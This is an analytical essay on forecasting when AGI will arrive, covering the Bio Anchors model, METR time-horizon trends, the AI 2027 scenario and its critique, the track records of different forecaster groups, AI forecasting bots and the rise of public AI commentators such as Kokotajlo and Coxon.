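The clearest lesson is that the model understated the uncertainty. Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to AGI arriving as early as a typical forecaster now expects. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, pointed out that she had used fixed values for the price of computing and the efficiency of algorithms. Using a range for each would have widened the final distribution, and a formal test would have shown how much the forecast depended on algorithms. The blogger Nostalgebraist similarly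 complained that a model that looks complicated can depend on one or two numbers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the approach. He expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant before 2050, much as new methods had made it possible by 1920 to build an aeroplane, which no amount of money could have done in 1900. No such method had appeared by February 2026, and AI had improved mostly through more computing power and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra had assumed. But Yudkowsky was right that her date left too little room for early surprises.

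### From task lengths to dates

Bio Anchors extrapolates trends in the inputs to AI, which requires guessing how much input is enough. Time horizons don't require that guess because they are a measure of what AI can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on tasks in software and AI research, then has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take those people an hour. METR found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

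If the doubling time stays constant, the wait for a longer horizon is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed. Going from one hour to a work-month of about 167 hours takes log₂(167), or 7.4 doublings, which is 52 months at seven months per doubling and 30 months at four. The best models had an 80% horizon of about three hours in September 2026. That leaves 5.8 doublings, so they would reach a work-month in early 2030 at the slower rate and in August 2028 at the faster one.

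The choice of rate matters so much because the trend may have sped up. METR's figures for 2024 and 2025 alone gave a doubling time of about three and a half months, but they covered only a few models. METR suggested that companies had begun training models specifically to act as agents, which could lead to lasting faster growth or to a single jump followed by a return to the old rate. The trend also depends on spending. OpenAI's spending on computing for research grew exponentially over the same years, so extending the trend assumes that this spending will keep growing or that something else will take its place.

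An AI with a month-long horizon could not necessarily do a month's work in every job. METR's tasks are mostly well specified, with clear tests of success, whereas much of real research is deciding what to work on. The people METR timed were also unfamiliar with the tasks. Experts working on their own projects would finish faster, so the AI's horizon would be shorter if measured against them. Forecasters who use the trend therefore have to choose which horizon on METR's tasks corresponds to the milestone they care about, and their choices can differ greatly.

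### How AI 2027 put its scenario together

*AI 2027* uses trends like these inside a story. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then discarded that version and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 readers. They later wrote a second, more hopeful ending that branches off from roughly the same events. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, and includes figures such as the amount of computing that goes into each of its models.

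Writing a forecast as a month-by-month story makes forecasters commit to details. A person who expects AGI in 2030 may never have considered what governments would do in 2029, but has to decide in order to write the story. However, readers may think a chain of plausible steps is more likely than it is. If a story has ten independent steps that are each 90% likely, the chance that all ten happen is only about 35%.

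The dates came from a separate timelines forecast, published with its code, for a "superhuman coder". This is roughly an AI that can do an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. One of its two methods extended METR's trend in five steps:

1. Start in 2025 with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of about four and a half months.
2. Choose the horizon at which AI would count as a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland chose ten years, and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half.
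3. Choose a curve. The forecasters gave roughly equal weight to exponential growth and to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.
4. Shorten the wait, because AI will speed up AI research along the way, and add a few months for the superhuman coder to become cheap.
5. Repeat the calculation many times with slightly different inputs to get a spread of dates.

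The forecasters preferred their other method. It estimated when AI would reach the top score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then added time to account for the differences between those tasks and real work.

### The curve that reaches infinity

titotal (2025), the pseudonym of a computational physicist who describes himself as no expert on AI, went through this code for *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. His most serious objection concerns the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after it takes 10% less time, the waits add up to 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + …, and the total can never exceed 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The curve therefore fits infinitely many doublings into less than four years. When titotal calculated its value for 2030, he got a negative number with an imaginary part.

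The starting point and the target hardly affect the date this curve predicts. Before the end of 2029, a model that began with a time horizon of one nanosecond would reach a horizon of a trillion years. A Reddit user ran the full simulation, which also includes exponential growth, with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

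The forecasters' own inputs show how much the forecast depends on the choice of curve. The table gives the wait, starting from a 15-minute horizon, before adjusting for cost or for AI speeding up research.

| Target horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 work-months (Jurkovic) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 work-years (Lifland) | 73 months | 37 months |

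Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed about the target task length by a factor of 80. That difference moves the forecast date by more than two years if growth is exponential, but by only eight months if it is superexponential. Anyone who favours superexponential growth can therefore get an early date without settling which task length matters.

The forecasters gave several arguments for faster-than-exponential growth, which titotal found weak. One was that, for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one day to two. He replied that an amateur can do a week-long job by following tutorials, whereas a year-long project usually takes someone with years of experience. He added that AI models learn from examples, and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. Another argument was that METR's recent trend was faster. That could support many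 curves, and the forecasters had not explained why each doubling should take exactly 10% less time. At first they did not vary the 10% in their simulations, although it was among the most influential numbers in the model.

A third argument was backwards. The forecasters took the shrinking delay between finishing a model and releasing it as a sign that progress was speeding up more than public data showed. But if older models waited longer for release, companies had finished them earlier than the release dates suggest, so the same improvement took place over a longer period and the true growth was slower.

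### What the forecasters conceded

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it came out, then replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal a $500 bounty for the mistakes he had found and agreed to drop the argument about release dates. They also admitted that a graph they had posted on social media did not represent a typical run of their model, and that perhaps they should not have used RE-Bench at all. The write-up had not made clear that its "exponential" case grew faster than exponentially once AI started to speed up research, or that the forecasters had adjusted their RE-Bench dates by judgement after fitting a curve to the data. Lifland's updated model, published shortly before the critique, already treated the 10% as uncertain.

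They still thought growth might be superexponential. Lifland had put the probability at 45%, and he argued that the case is strongest at long horizons, since going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks feels much easier than going from one day to ten. That argument is reasonable for horizons of centuries, but it gives little support for superexponential growth from hours to weeks, the step the forecast depends on most. He conceded that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. Even without superexponential growth, he thought there would be more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. His updated model gave a 25–40% chance of one by then, with medians of 2029 and 2030.

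The two sides also disagree about when a flawed model is worth publishing. Lifland and Kokotajlo called theirs the least bad one available and invited others to do better. They argued that a published model at least lets people see where its dates come from, but titotal thought the polished graphs and simulations made guesses look more rigorous than they were. Other readers were divided. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the scrutiny but finds that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* describes trying out the code before the critique appeared and setting the chance of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious.

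The critique weakens the case for an early median much more than the case for taking 2027 seriously. A few years of measurements cannot show which of several curves AI will follow, so the forecasters had to choose one by judgement. But a critic who is sure that growth will be exponential is also relying on judgement, based on the same few years of data.

The exchange also supports the claim that outsiders can check a model. A physicist working in his spare time found errors in a famous forecast, and the forecasters corrected some of them within weeks. He could do this because they had published about 300 lines of code. He could not check their final "all things considered" dates in the same way, because they had adjusted those for politics and the economy without explaining how.

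### Coding speed-up as a second anchor

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had accepted much of the criticism of time horizons. Lifland and colleagues called the method's weaknesses "huge". They did not know what horizon an automated coder would need, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough, and different views about superexponential growth led to vastly different dates. They therefore added two other ways to estimate when an automated coder would arrive. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other, which they prefer, extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at those companies.

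An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's inputs were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore rise from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

The choice of target affects the forecast less here than it does with time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median figure in the full model, delays the automated coder by about four months. The present uplift matters more, and nobody knows it well. METR's study of programmers found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 4 times. With Kokotajlo's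 other inputs unchanged, the automated coder arrives in spring 2030 if the present uplift is 1.04, and in autumn 2027 if it is 4.

The doubling time depends on the staff surveys too. Taken at face value, they show uplift minus 1 doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to three and a half months, because Anthropic's newest model was unusually good compared with the company's longer trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it to five, partly because some colleagues thought growth was slower. If staff always overestimate uplift minus 1 by the same proportion, the doubling time is unaffected. But if they became more enthusiastic about AI during those seven months, the surveys would make growth look faster than it was.

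All three methods gave similar dates for an automated coder, which the group found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had applied each method without knowing the others' results. The same few forecasters chose the inputs for all three, and they already had a date in mind, which could have influenced their choices.

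## Whose forecasts of AI progress have come closest

Researchers, superforecasters, company heads and modellers have forecast when AGI will arrive, as well as nearer-term outcomes such as test scores and company revenue. The target dates for many of the nearer-term forecasts have now passed.

### What AI researchers expected of particular tasks

The 352 researchers who answered the 2016 survey estimated when AI would manage each of 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a high-school history essay. In 2023, Asterisk checked their median dates and found six too early and six too late. Most of the misses were small, and the researchers got the year exactly right for the history essay.

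The researchers' forecasts about mathematics have since proved much further off. Their median date for AI proving theorems as hard as those in the top mathematics journals was 2066, but AI solved hundreds of important open problems in 2026. They did not expect AI to match the best competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, until 2051, which also looks decades too late. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

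Some games and physical tasks have taken longer than the researchers expected. Their median forecast was 2020 for beating the best *Angry Birds* players and mid-2021 for folding laundry as well as the best humans, but AI had done neither by 2023. Nine other tasks that AI had not done by then, such as assembling any Lego set, had a median date of 2026, so those forecasts can only now be checked. The date for theorems was forty years too late, while the dates that have passed are so far at most about six years too early, though a task that AI still can't do may turn out to be decades away.

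Researchers did much worse when AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022. By Asterisk's count, nine tasks came earlier than their median dates and none came later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early. They also predicted future dates for some things AI had already done. An AI had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but their median date for that level of play was 2027. Three months after the survey ended, ChatGPT managed five tasks that they had placed four to ten years away.

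Asterisk suggests that people forecast when AI will manage a task by picking a number of years that sounds reasonable for its difficulty, whatever year they are asked. The median dates moved three years later in the six years between the surveys, halfway between not moving, as they would if people named a fixed date, and moving six years, as they would if people named a fixed wait. If Asterisk is right, the researchers' good results in 2016 were partly luck, because "five to ten years" was about right for many tasks then and far too long in 2022.

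### Superforecasters and experts on the same questions

In the 2022 persuasion tournament, superforecasters and experts answered the same questions, so their forecasts can be compared directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by 2025. Four of the 38 concerned AI's performance on tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

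| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

On average, the experts gave these outcomes a 24.6% chance and the superforecasters 9.7%. The experts came closer, but both groups thought the outcomes unlikely. On the olympiad question, which AI settled in July 2025, the superforecasters' Brier score would be 0.95 and the experts' 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score.

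Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture almost twice as much carbon dioxide from the air as the superforecasters did, and both forecasts were more than thirty times too high. Experts in both subjects expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their lead on AI may be due as much to optimism about their field as to knowledge of it.

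Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and assuming the current trend would continue. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favored these rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to suggest an edge over the no-change rule but not over the trend rule.

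Superforecasters also did badly in an earlier contest. From 2021 to 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI's scores on MATH and other tests. According to Sarma and colleagues, superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margins, while Metaculus users and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. Machine-learning researchers improved in the second year, but the superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

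### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its followers to forecast what AI would do by the end of that year. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of the 421 respondents, who were mostly junior. Of the 73% who reported some professional or academic experience in AI, four-fifths had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, far earlier than the 2047 in the large survey of published researchers.

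| Test | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; skilled humans score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The respondents underestimated progress on Cybench and OSWorld, overestimated it on SWE-bench and were almost exactly right on the other two. Some guessed too low on Cybench because they thought developers would avoid publishing high hacking scores, which might attract scrutiny. The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still answering, and the best score jumped from 2% to 24%. The median forecast from before the announcement was about 30%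 below the eventual result, and the median from afterwards was about 10% above it.

The respondents were furthest off on revenue. They forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualized revenue (December's revenue multiplied by twelve) of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. Many of them assumed growth that at the high end meant a tripling of revenue, but even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19 billion.

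They were also overconfident about revenue. Some respondents gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For SWE-bench, 87% of the ranges contained it, but for revenue only 58% did.

Cotra, who built Bio Anchors, came third in this contest. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reports that her forecasts were too high on almost every test and far too low on revenue, which she had put at $17 billion. In January 2026 she forecast $110 billion for the same three companies by December. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). She seems to have underestimated revenue again, even though she had just studied her earlier mistake, but her range went up to $300 billion.

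### Todd's ranking of the groups

In October 2026, Todd compared the forecasts of superforecasters, AI researchers, company heads and himself over the previous 18 months. Many of the forecasts came from the LEAP panel, which he joined in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
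| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualized revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
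| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by more than the table shows. He did better on time horizons. He predicted six hours by the end of 2026, which still looked about right in October.

In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The heads of AI companies were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and they were off only slightly. When they promised something within six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked well. Musk's promises about self-driving cars would still have been wrong after that adjustment, so it may work only for forecasts about AI models.

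Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI began improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether that would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. If a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a gain of two points and expects another two will fall further behind each time.

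Few people foresaw how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. One was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who in 2025 thought world-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the industry, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

The AI Digest's volunteers forecast progress on the FrontierMath test far more accurately than LEAP's experts, despite having much less experience, which complicates Todd's ranking of experts above superforecasters. Early in 2025, the volunteers expected a score of 40% by the end of that year. Months later, Todd predicted 32% by the end of 2026, and he was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel. Following AI closely, or simply expecting it to improve fast, seems to have mattered more than seniority.

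Todd is not a neutral judge, because he has argued since March 2025 that there is a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and his finding that nearly everyone was too cautious supports that view. But he reports his own worst misses, and most of the outcomes he uses are published numbers that his critics can check.

### How AI 2027's authors graded themselves

*AI 2027* includes many numbers in its story, partly so that it could be checked later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A note added in July raised this to 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70–90%.

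The pace is the actual speed of progress divided by the speed in the scenario, so 1 means that progress matches the scenario and 0.5 means that it is half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The leading company in the story reached $500 billion two months later, in June, but OpenAI took six months, until October. Its valuation therefore rose at about a third of the predicted pace. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of the predicted $18 billion.

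Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged these ratios, got 65%, and used that figure to adjust the scenario's dates. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. They thought slower growth in computing power and staff would delay it further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

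The average depends heavily on the authors' own choices. When they grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories, they got 58–66%. When they averaged the individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. Grouping gave lower averages, but it stops a subject with many predictions from dominating the result.

The authors also had to choose which time-horizon curve to grade themselves against. AI was moving at 0.66 times the pace predicted by the curve on the faulty graph they had shared in 2025, but at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a typical run of their actual model. A strict outside grader might have used the curve they published.

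In August they dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including those about test scores in mid-2025. They had predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise from 72% to 85% by then, but it reached only 74.5%. Removing a miss like that raises the average, so the improvement from 65% to 70–90% does not come entirely from faster progress. They disclosed the change and publish their figures in a spreadsheet, so others can recalculate with the old predictions included.

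Not all their choices helped them. One of their measures is how much AI speeds up research at AI companies, which outsiders cannot observe. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the authors called their figure an "educated guess". They had lowered their estimate of the early-2025 speed-up after a METR study suggested that AI tools were helping programmers less than people thought. The lower estimate made progress look far behind schedule, even though AI had become more useful to researchers during the year.

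Their largest error was about public attention. In the scenario, many more Americans come to name AI as a leading problem, but the survey the authors had chosen to measure this showed no change. They then wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. They may be right, but people who grade their own forecasts are more likely to look for faults in a measure when it shows they were wrong.

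A high grade would not show that the group's probabilities were right, either. The scenario was faster than their medians, so they should have expected a pace somewhat below 1. Kokotajlo nevertheless used the 75% figure as evidence in August and moved his date for an automated coder one month earlier. An error in the grading can therefore carry over into the next forecast.

### How far the ranking can be trusted

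In most of these results from 2022 to 2026, people who expected fast progress on AI tests came closer than people who expected slow progress. But the results provide far fewer independent pieces of evidence than there were questions, because the same few advances raised scores in mathematics, coding and computer use.

If n forecasts have errors of similar size, and the average correlation between the errors is ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasts. For 20 questions and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two independent forecasts. In effect, Todd tested whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue. It did, so the optimists won on almost every question. If progress had returned to its earlier rate, they would have lost on most of them, and the superforecasters might have been the most accurate.

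Grades can also go out of date within months. In mid-2026, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* graded a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who had sketched a scenario with AI revenue of about $100 billion a year. The scorecard put revenue well below that, at about $25 billion for OpenAI and about $20 billion for Anthropic. By August the two companies had combined revenue of more than $100 billion a year.

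Individual predictions that attract attention have often been too optimistic, as jessicata found for 2025. This is partly because people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make such predictions. For example, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. An AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. If that result stands, McLau's prediction was less than a year too early, a much smaller error than that of the median researcher, whose forecast was about 28 years too late.

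Forecasts about AI's effects on society have not erred in the same direction as forecasts about test scores. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic growth or employment by now. The AI Digest's respondents thought 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. The State of AI Report had predicted that a major retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents by 2026, but its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) could not show that any had. Of the 69 forecasts the report has graded since 2018, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 did not. It attaches no probabilities to its forecasts, so nobody can tell whether that is a good record.

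An analysis for Open Philanthropy had already found this split in 2023. Metaculus users had underestimated progress on AI tests but overestimated economic indicators and growth in computing power. The main exception is AI companies' revenue, which almost everyone has underestimated. But a company's sales can grow fivefold in a year without much visible effect on a national economy.

AI's progress has also varied between kinds of task. In January 2026, Cotra chose five tasks that she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing that year, and five harder ones that she gave a 20% chance. By August, AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics and roughly on track in video. No AI had come close to organizing a wedding for 100 guests, one of her harder tasks, and she was unsure whether one could plan a child's birthday party. She judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had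 predicted. But she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which also tend to be easier for AI.

No one yet knows whether people who forecast test scores well also forecast AGI well. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later, and found no significant difference in how well the two groups had predicted scores on tests related to AI research. Someone who expects scores to climb quickly may still think AGI is distant if she doubts that the tests measure what matters. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-run risks.

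The evidence gives good reason to distrust forecasts that assume AI will soon slow down on tasks with checkable answers. It gives much less reason to prefer 2028 to 2040 as a date for AGI, because that date also depends on progress at tasks that nobody has measured well. One of the tournament's questions, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, will test the long-range forecasts more directly. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts put it at 9%.

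### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have become good forecasters sooner than some forecasters thought possible. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won that summer's contest by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points.

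The best human forecasters still have an edge as individuals, since professionals took the top four places when Metaculus ranked everyone separately. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so adding weaker forecasters to the pool made the average much worse.

De Neufville judged in 2025 that bots could not yet compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they have come close to human performance (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). He works with a company that makes such bots. He cites the Forecasting Research Institute's finding in July that bots had probably reached parity with skilled people on its ForecastBench test. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, replies in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that superforecasters still led the test's overall ranking, and that the questions settled so far were mostly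 short-run ones with plenty of data.

Some studies claim that bots beat superforecasters on questions whose answers were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on these results because information about the outcome can leak into what the bot reads. The Metaculus contests avoid this problem by using questions about the future.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, takes it as settled that the bots do well on ordinary questions and asks how quickly their performance drops on unusual ones, such as how one event would change the chance of another. When AGI will arrive is also an unusual question. A bot can cheaply answer thousands of questions and build a long track record in a few months, but it has had no more practice than a person at forecasting an event that has never happened.

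## How people become recognised authorities on the future of AI

Few of the people who did well in these comparisons are famous. Journalists and officials have mostly turned to others, who became known through an essay, a resignation or a scientific prize. Some of them worked for decades before the public noticed them, and one went from being unknown to appearing on national television in about a day.

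### Five careers

| Person | Background | What brought wide attention | How long recognition took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Self-taught; co-founded an AI institute in 2000 | Essay in *Time*, March 2023 | 23 years, then one day |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Pioneer of neural networks | Departure from Google, May 2023 | Immediate, after some 50 years of research |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Philosophy graduate student; two years at OpenAI | Resignation, April 2024; *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Nearly three years after his first notable forecast |
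| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Economics graduate; about a year at OpenAI | Essay series, June 2024 | Weeks within the AI industry |
| Jacob Coxon | Mathematician; three years at AI companies | Resignation post, September 2026 | One day |

Yudkowsky attended neither high school nor college. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, which became MIRI, and spent the next two decades writing about how a superhuman AI might escape human control. He had a devoted readership online and some influence on academics, but few journalists called him. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, *Time* published his essay calling for a worldwide halt to large training runs. The next day a Fox News reporter asked about it at a White House briefing and described him as an expert. Yudkowsky had shown he could identify a problem long before most researchers took it seriously. His forecasting record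 is thin, partly because he usually declines to give dates. In early 2022 he put the chance of AI winning gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 at 16% or more. That was too low, but closer than the 2.3% that superforecasters gave in the persuasion tournament that year.

Hinton already had as much scientific prestige as anyone in computing. He had worked on neural networks through long periods when most of the field dismissed them, and he shared the 2018 Turing Award. The *New York Times* reported his warnings about AI the day he left Google in May 2023, and television interviews followed within the week. He had thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but he now said 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". His research gave him a deep understanding of how these systems learn, which bears on whether they could become dangerous. It had not made him good at predicting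 when advances would come, as his forecast about radiologists showed, but few news reports distinguished between these two kinds of expertise.

Kokotajlo was a little-known researcher in August 2021, when he posted *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI, on the forum LessWrong. His colleagues credit him with predicting, more than a year before ChatGPT, both export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. Some of his predictions were too slow. He expected AI to match human experts at the negotiation game *Diplomacy* in 2025, but a Meta system was already playing at a high level in November 2022. OpenAI hired him in 2022. He resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he thought refusing would cost him most of his family's wealth. By June the *New York Times* was reporting his views on when AGI would arrive.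 In May 2025, weeks after *AI 2027* came out, Vice President JD Vance said in an interview that he had read it.

Aschenbrenner graduated first in his class from Columbia University at 19 and joined an OpenAI team working on how to control superhuman AI. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, accusing him of leaking information, which he disputed. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, an essay series of about 165 pages, which argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". People across the AI industry were soon discussing it. He then started an investment fund of the same name, which managed more than $1.5 billion by the summer of 2025.

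Unlike a journalist who quotes him, his investors risked their own money on his judgement. But the fund's profits are a poor test of his predicted date for AGI, because a fund that buys shares in chip makers and power companies can make large profits from a boom in data centres even if AGI takes until 2045. The essays' rough projection of AI revenue, which looked too high in mid-2026 and about right by August, is a better test, though it also concerns business more than general intelligence.

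### Jacob Coxon's week

Coxon became an authority faster than the other four, and his rise can be traced almost day by day through news reports. *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher* (2026), a profile based largely on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, describes him as a gifted but not unusual member of his field. A former colleague called him a "normal researcher". He won a silver and a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, studied mathematics at Cambridge, and used statistical models to trade on energy prices. In 2023 he joined OpenAI through a six-month residency for people new to AI research, and he specialised there in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. He moved to Anthropic in May 2026.

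On Tuesday 8 September he resigned and explained why on X, from an account with fewer than a hundred followers. He wrote that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press report that Fortune published as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

By Wednesday he had given an interview to Anderson Cooper, one of the best-known television journalists in the United States. According to TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026), his message was that nobody has to worry about AI wiping out the world "yet". The same day, CBS News published a story about his warning under the headline *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, with "AI expert" apparently referring to Coxon. Two days later the network described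 him more exactly in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*.

Politicians reacted almost as quickly. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that by Friday dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) credits the post with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. The speaker of the New York City Council then asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October, four weeks after his post.

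Coxon had shown competence, since both companies hired him for difficult technical work. But the work was not forecasting, and nobody could yet check whether he was right about the one date he had made famous, the end of the decade.

### A small field with few incumbents

Until recently, almost nobody had worked on the future of AI for even ten years, so newcomers did not have to compete with people who had thirty years' experience, as they would in medicine or law. In *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, Wiblin (2017) interviewed Brundage, who had worked on energy policy and moved into AI over "the past few years". Brundage was still finishing his doctorate, but he was already a research fellow at Oxford and had written a career guide to the subject. He later led policy research at OpenAI.

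When Wiblin asked how a beginner could catch up, Brundage couldn't name a standard text on AI policy. He suggested a colleague's reading list of academic papers and blog posts, and noted that some work existed only in Google Docs that researchers shared among themselves. He then advised keen beginners to contact the people doing the work. An able person could therefore catch up on the available writing fairly quickly, but needed the right contacts to learn the rest.

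When a field grows quickly, most of the people in it are new. If their number doubles every two years and nobody leaves, half have been there for less than two years and 82% for less than five, so someone with six years' experience is more experienced than most. AI forecasting may not have grown at exactly that rate, but most of the AI Digest's respondents were similarly new to AI.

The field is also small enough that the same people keep meeting. Three of Coxon's teammates from the mathematics olympiad went on to work at AI companies. In London he lived at Newspeak House, a shared house and event venue whose circle included Logan Graham, who now runs the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) lists both men among the expected witnesses, Graham for Anthropic and Coxon as a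 critic. Kokotajlo, who had worked with Coxon at OpenAI, was also expected. Councillors would have heard from several people who had known one another for years, so the opinions may not have been independent.

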